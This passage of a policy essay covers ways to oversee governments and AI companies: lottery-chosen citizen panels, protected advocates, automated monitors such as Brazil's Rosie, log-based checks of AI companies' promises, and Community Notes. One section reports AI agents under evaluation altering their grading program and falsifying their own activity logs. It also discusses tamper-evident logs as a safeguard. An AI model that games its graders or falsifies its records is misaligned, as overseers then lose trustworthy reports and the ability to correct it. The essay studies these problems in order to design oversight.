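A country can also choose some of its watchers by lot, as it chooses jurors. Organizers usually invite thousands of people at random, select a group that resembles the population, and give its members time and often pay to study a subject. The members question experts, discuss the evidence and write recommendations. A company can't cultivate them years in advance because nobody knows who they will be, and they don't need its donations because they don't run for reelection.

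Selection by lot also changes Downs's calculation, in which a citizen with $100,000 at stake had one cent's worth of reason to pay attention. Suppose a panel of 25 people has a 1% chance of stopping the president, and each member contributes equally. Each member then contributes a 1 in 2,500 chance, so her attention is worth $40, or two hours of her time. That is 4,000 times as much as before but still far too little for a proper investigation, which is why paying the members matters.

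People do learn when they have the time. In 1994, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought about 300 randomly chosen Britons to Manchester for a weekend to discuss crime. Afterward the participants answered more factual questions correctly, and many had changed their views. Since 2010, panels of about 24 Oregon voters have spent several days studying a ballot measure, and the state has printed their one-page findings in the pamphlet it mails to every voter. John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read these findings knew more about the measure. A few people can therefore study a measure on behalf of millions, but the state doesn't fund the panels, so they depend on donations.

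Officials act on some panels' recommendations but not others. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament held a referendum the following year, and 66% voted for repeal. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months writing 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The members met again in 2021 and rated the government's response about three out of ten. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reviewed 55 panels in 2020 and found that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of cases. That figure may be too high, because governments are more likely to publicize the panels whose advice they followed.

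One remedy is to require the government to respond to a panel's recommendations. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has decided since 2019 which subjects panels study. The regional parliament must discuss the panels' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. This makes it harder to ignore a panel quietly, but a government that doesn't mind criticism can still reject the recommendations.

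Most panels also see only what organizers and experts show them, so they are better at judging an abuse than at discovering one. In 2023, for example, Meta chose the subject when it asked 1,545 people in four countries how chatbots should behave. California's civil grand juries have more power to investigate. Every county appoints one each year, usually made up of 19 residents, and draws the final names by lot. Members can inspect local government records and question officials, who must reply to their recommendations in writing within 60 or 90 days. But many counties pay jurors only about $15 a day, so few people can serve unless they are retired. A better-paid jury with security clearances could examine police contracts that are kept secret and send its findings to a court.

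### Advocates with a right to intervene

A permanent advocate can develop expertise that a temporary panel lacks. Many US states fund an office to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office can demand the company's figures, call witnesses and appeal the regulator's decision. Households benefit even if they have never heard of the case. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators tended to allow electricity companies lower profits in states with such an advocate. A state could give a similar office the right to intervene when a company seeks approval for a data center or when the police buy an AI system.

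Such an advocate would also need access to secrets. The US court that approves surveillance for national security used to hear almost exclusively from the government. After Edward Snowden exposed some of this surveillance, Congress told the court in 2015 to appoint outside experts with security clearances to advise it in new or important cases. But the judges can decline to appoint one, and the experts cannot appeal the court's rulings. An advocate with the right to take part in these cases and to appeal would be a much stronger check.

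South Africa shows that an advocate can make even a president respond. Its Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, investigated state spending on President Jacob Zuma's private home, including a swimming pool, an amphitheater and a chicken run. In 2014 she told him to repay part of the cost, but he refused, and parliament decided that he owed nothing. Two opposition parties took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously in 2016 that her instructions were binding unless a court set them aside. Zuma then repaid about 7.8 million rand.

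The office depended heavily on the person who held it. Courts overturned several reports by Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, and parliament removed her in 2023 for misconduct and incompetence. An honest advocate can also be fired for doing the job well. In January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

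Britain protects its chief public auditor better. The Comptroller and Auditor General serves a single ten-year term, so has no need to seek reappointment. The prime minister can nominate someone only with the agreement of the member of parliament who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, traditionally a member of the opposition. Dismissing the auditor requires a vote in both houses. A public advocate for AI could have the same protection, though it would be weaker against a prime minister whose party controlled both houses.

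## Which designs make monitoring automatic?

Even a well-protected auditor can read only a small share of a government's records. Monitoring that is on by default could cover far more without citizens having to decide anything, but somebody still has to read what it finds and act on it.

### What a default can do

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from retirement savings. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically but let them drop out. Among employees hired under the new system, 86% were saving, compared with 49% of those hired the year before. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution rate of 3%, which few earlier employees had chosen.

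People who keep a default savings rate will probably also keep their AI agent's default settings. If the agent's maker sets it to tell users about crimes but not about changes in who commands the police, most users may never learn what it leaves out.

Organ donation shows the limits of defaults. Austrian law presumes that people agree to donate their organs after death, while Germany asks them to sign up. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) reported that more than 99% of Austrians counted as willing donors, compared with 12% of Germans. But Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in deceased-donor rates between those that presume consent and those that don't. A transplant also requires a hospital to identify the donor, talk to the family and find a surgeon in time.

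Acting on an alert is harder than staying enrolled in a savings plan, where the employer moves the money every month and the saver does nothing. Each alert requires a new decision, usually while the recipient is busy with something else, and she may have learned that most alerts are unimportant. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that even doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

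Suppose that 86% of citizens leave a monitor switched on, 30% of those open a particular alert, and 5% of those who open it do something about it. The share of citizens who act is then

0.86 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.3%

If everyone kept a default-on monitor running, only 1.5% of citizens would act. If they had to sign up for it and only 49% did, the share would fall to 0.7%. Because so few would act even with the default, default-on monitoring is likely to achieve more if its findings go first to people whose job is to respond.

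### Expense claims and avoided votes

Brazil has tried automatic monitoring for about a decade. The lower house of its Congress reimburses members for meals, travel and other costs, up to about $15,000 a month each. Its staff received around 20,000 receipts a month and checked them by hand. In 2016 a group of citizens started Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade) and raised more than $20,000 from the public to build a program called Rosie. *Empowering political participation through artificial intelligence* (Savaget, Chiarini and Evans, 2018) describes how Rosie read the claims and calculated the probability that each was irregular. An employee of a government auditing agency told the team that the agency couldn't properly investigate expenses below about $25,000, so Rosie covered claims that officials were likely to miss.

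In about six months, Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims. The team reviewed them and reported 629, or about 8%, to the authorities, naming 216 of the 513 members. According to one set of receipts, somebody had eaten 12 kilograms of food in a single meal. *Bots against corruption* (Odilla, 2023) reports that politicians publicly apologized and promised to repay the money, but not how many repaid it or faced a penalty.

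Rosie also posted suspicious claims on Twitter. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy* (2026) gives a $2,000 lunch as an example of what Rosie looked for. The account had more than 40,000 followers, according to the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*. But Odilla found that its posts got fewer shares and likes than its creators had hoped, and that public engagement with such projects declined over time.

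Rosie depended on clear rules. The lower house doesn't reimburse alcohol or meals for other people, so a program can search for beer, wine or a second main course. The team left the Senate out at first because its rules were vaguer. Depending on clear rules would seriously limit a monitor looking for power grabs, because a president who changes the police's chain of command may not break any rule that a programmer could write down.

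Brazilian auditors have their own program, Alice, which reads government tenders and contracts every day and emails them about possible problems. Its alerts led to the suspension of two tenders in one state and forced an agency in another to redo a notice. But auditors complained that Alice overloaded their inboxes, and they had too few staff to check everything. Alice's accuracy was 88% in testing and 74% in a later audit. None of the 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools in Odilla's survey made decisions without human supervision.

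In California, the nonprofit news organization CalMatters launched the Digital Democracy database in 2024 and has trained journalists in more than 20 newsrooms to use it. The database contains transcripts and video of public hearings, along with records of bills, votes, lobbyists and donations. AI searches it for anomalies, such as a legislator whose change of position is tied to a large donation, and lists them on "tip sheets" for reporters, as Schneier on Security's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* explains.

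CalMatters credits the project with powering four investigations in 2025. They showed that legislators had:

- given hundreds of millions of dollars to questionable local projects during a budget shortfall
- regularly cut off members of the public who came to testify
- continued to avoid difficult votes a year after an award-winning investigation had exposed the practice

The fourth revealed that one legislator had misled the public for decades about his record as a police officer.

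The finding about avoided votes is the most informative about public vigilance. In California a bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so a legislator can help kill it by not voting, and her opponents can't point to a "no" on her record. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* also reported on this. Legislators knew that journalists had exposed them and kept avoiding votes. After the later story, several promised to do better.

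| Program | What it flagged | What people did | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie | More than 8,000 expense claims in about six months | Reported 629, naming 216 legislators | Apologies and promises to repay, with no total for repayments or penalties |
| Alice | Irregular tenders, by daily email | Auditors checked some of the alerts | Two tenders suspended and one notice redone |
| Digital Democracy | Unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest, with no published total in CalMatters's account | Reporters investigated | Four investigations in 2025, and promises from several legislators |

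All three programs made it much easier to find possible wrongdoing but relied on a few people to act on it. Ryan Sabalow, the reporter behind the California investigations, says in the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* that journalists still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes.

### Answers without secrets

Rosie and Digital Democracy rely on records that anyone can read, but the police and AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of theirs secret. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes a partial solution called structured transparency, which would let outsiders hold an institution to account in detail without exposing its sensitive information. An overseer asks a specific question, an AI system examines the confidential records in a secure environment, and the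 overseer receives only the answer.

The British Post Office scandal shows why this could be valuable. For years the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, because its Horizon accounting software wrongly showed that money was missing. The Post Office insisted that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely, but engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could. An overseer able to check that one claim against internal records could have discovered it was false without seeing any customer's data.

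In the simplest version, auditors who already have access to confidential records use AI to read more of them. This is feasible with current technology. A more ambitious system would continuously compare an institution's public statements with its incoming records and publish summaries of any contradictions. No human would see all the data. The system would have to raise very few false alarms, and legislatures would probably have to pass new laws to give it access to the records.

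In the example of the president who takes control of the police's AI systems, an overseer could ask whether anyone outside the police had given those systems an order since January. The answer might be "yes, 14 times, from two accounts in the president's office", which would reveal nothing about criminal investigations.

Badly chosen questions could still expose secrets. If an overseer asks how many informants the police have in a city, and then how many they have outside one district, subtracting the second answer from the first reveals the number in that district. Somebody therefore has to limit the questions, and a court would be a better choice than the police, who could refuse the embarrassing ones.

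The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a related proposal for AI that governments use themselves. US federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Caputo would require a file on each system that an agency uses to make decisions, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to follow the same kind of public procedure as for rewriting the rule. Under a similar law for police AI, the president couldn't quietly have a supplier update it to put his orders first.

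### Testing one promise

Michiel Bakker, who warned in his talk that AI agents will replace human witnesses, also proposed a way to monitor those agents. He argues that citizens have new tools for turning their views into commitments, but no practical way to check at scale whether institutions keep those commitments. For example, an AI company might promise that nobody, including its chief executive, will use its strongest unreleased model without safeguards unless the safety team approves it first. Bakker's automated oversight would check such a promise in four steps.

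1. Read the logs. The oversight system examines the records of all four million requests to the model in a month. Each record gives the time, the account, the version of the model and whether the safeguards were on. The system doesn't need to know what anyone asked.
2. Test the commitment. The safeguards were off for 2,000 requests. For each one, the system looks for an earlier approval that names the user and hasn't expired. It finds 1,988. Nine of the other requests came from an engineer whose approval had expired the day before, and three came from the chief executive, who had no approval.
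3. Sign the verdict. The system issues a statement of what it checked and the 12 violations it found, with a digital signature. Anyone can use the signature to confirm who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since.
4. Escalate serious violations. The engineer's manager deals with his nine requests. The company's board and a regulator receive the other three and ask the chief executive to explain them. If they don't respond by a deadline, the system tells the public that the company broke its promise.

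A machine can check this commitment because it comes down to yes-or-no questions, which a promise to use AI responsibly does not. Companies that expected automatic tests might start making vaguer promises.

The signature also doesn't make the verdict correct. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that a named person sign the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it, and that outsiders repeat a sample of the tests.

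A bigger problem is that the logs may be false or incomplete. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents under evaluation altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs. It recommends that the system watching an agent, never the agent, write the record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) discusses digitally signed records that form a chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches, but the chain can't reveal events that were never recorded.

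Companies may not know which agents they have. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running. The figure is rough, and a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. One way to look for gaps in a company's logs is to compare them with something harder to hide, such as electricity use. If metered electricity use suggests that the company's chips did 100,000 hours of work and the logs account for only 93,000, somebody should find out what happened in the other 7,000.

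The company being examined usually also controls the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. At an AI company, that is often the company itself. An outside body could receive a copy of each entry as soon as the software creates it, so the company couldn't delete that copy later. The entries could stay encrypted until an investigator had a reason to open them.

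### Notes that both sides accept

An automatic system also needs a way to decide which warnings the public should see, and people may not trust a government or an AI company to choose. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, leaves the choice to volunteers, who write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows each published note to everyone who sees the post, so notes can help create common knowledge without readers having to sign up.

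At first the notes with the most support won. In March 2022, X (then called Twitter) began to require support from people with different viewpoints, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe. The system doesn't ask raters about their politics. It estimates their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a model that Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

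predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is how much the note appeals to that viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints. A note is published only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other tests.

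Suppose there are two political camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for everyone. If the first camp gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, then

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5, and the note fails. It still fails if 90 of its 100 raters belong to the first camp, even though its average rating is 0.9. A note that gets an average of 0.8 from each camp has an i_n of 0.6 and an f_n of 0, so it passes.

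That example leaves out a safeguard against publishing notes on too few ratings. In effect, the system adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, so the popular note would need 18 real ratings to reach a score of 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed all the other main tests and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

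Published notes are usually good. Medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other research found that notes reduced the sharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and by then most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6% and has concluded that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly fallen since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a note can also disappear after publication if later ratings go against it.

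AI has not solved this because it mostly helps people write notes, but notes get too few ratings. Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this added almost 36,000 notes, which a sample of the public rated about as highly as notes that only X had published. But when both systems published a note, Laprevotte's typically did so less than an hour earlier.

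South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, so a warning that took 26 hours would have come too late. Requiring opponents to agree also gives each side something close to a veto. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that such systems may neglect claims that are demonstrably true but contentious, and simulations suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters can suppress a helpful note. A president's supporters could therefore block a note saying he had seized control of the police, though they might accept one that only quoted the contract. Agreement between opponents is a good reason to trust a warning, but officials shouldn't wait for it before they investigate.

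### Patrols that lead to action

These designs could make up for one another's weaknesses. Machines could inspect everything and pass the most suspicious cases to a few people with the power to intervene, and the public could check that those people were doing their job.

A law could require the police to send an independent audit office every AI contract, software update and change in who may give the systems orders, and could deny each one legal force until the office receives it. The police would then have a reason to report changes themselves. Britain uses a similar incentive for company loans, where a lender that doesn't register its claim on a company's property within 21 days can lose that claim if the company goes bankrupt. The audit office would still need surprise inspections to find changes the police made without reporting them.

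If the office receives 20,000 records a year, an AI system might flag 400. Because most alarms about rare abuses are false and similar models make similar mistakes, a checker with a different design examines those 400 and passes on 40. Human reviewers investigate all 40, along with a random 2% of the remaining records. The random checks matter because a president's aides could practice on commercial AI models until their documents raised no alarm. If they spread an abuse over 50 harmless-looking changes, the chance that reviewers examine at least one is

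1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

They would still have to recognize what they were looking at. About 440 two-hour investigations would take 880 hours, less than half of one person's working year, so even a small office would have time to study the most worrying cases in depth.

The office would have to match the number of alerts to what its staff can review. If reviewers can handle 30 a week and the machines produce 40, the backlog will exceed 1,000 after two years. The office could review the most serious alerts first and publish the size of the backlog, so that legislators could see when the office needed more staff.

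Findings of abuse also need to have consequences. One useful model is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. If a company that loses a federal contract complains to the GAO in time, the contracting agency usually has to pause the contract for up to 100 days while the GAO considers the complaint. A serious finding about a change to the police's AI could trigger a similar pause, and a court could then decide whether to cancel the change. The president would have to persuade the court before he could proceed. However, agencies can override the GAO's pause by citing urgent circumstances, and a president who wants control of the police will probably say that the matter is urgent, so only a court should be able to lift the pause on police AI.

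The office would also need protection from the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer stop the president from dismissing the heads of expert agencies, which Caputo describes as the end of a 90-year settlement. An American audit office would therefore be safer as part of Congress, like the GAO, whose head the president can't dismiss.

Automatic monitoring can also be used against citizens. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian program known as Robodebt compared welfare payments with tax records and sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. An audit office that collected every police record would hold information about victims and suspects that a future government could misuse. The office should receive only the records that show who controls the AI and how they have configured it, and leave individual cases to courts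 and complaints bodies. It should also log its staff's searches so that another auditor can check them.

Most citizens would not have to read any of this. The office could publish a signed report every month, and a personal AI could check the signature and notify its user only of a serious violation or a missing report. If the president shut the office down, millions of people could learn of the missing report on the same day. A public page listing each month's report would let them see that everyone else knew too.
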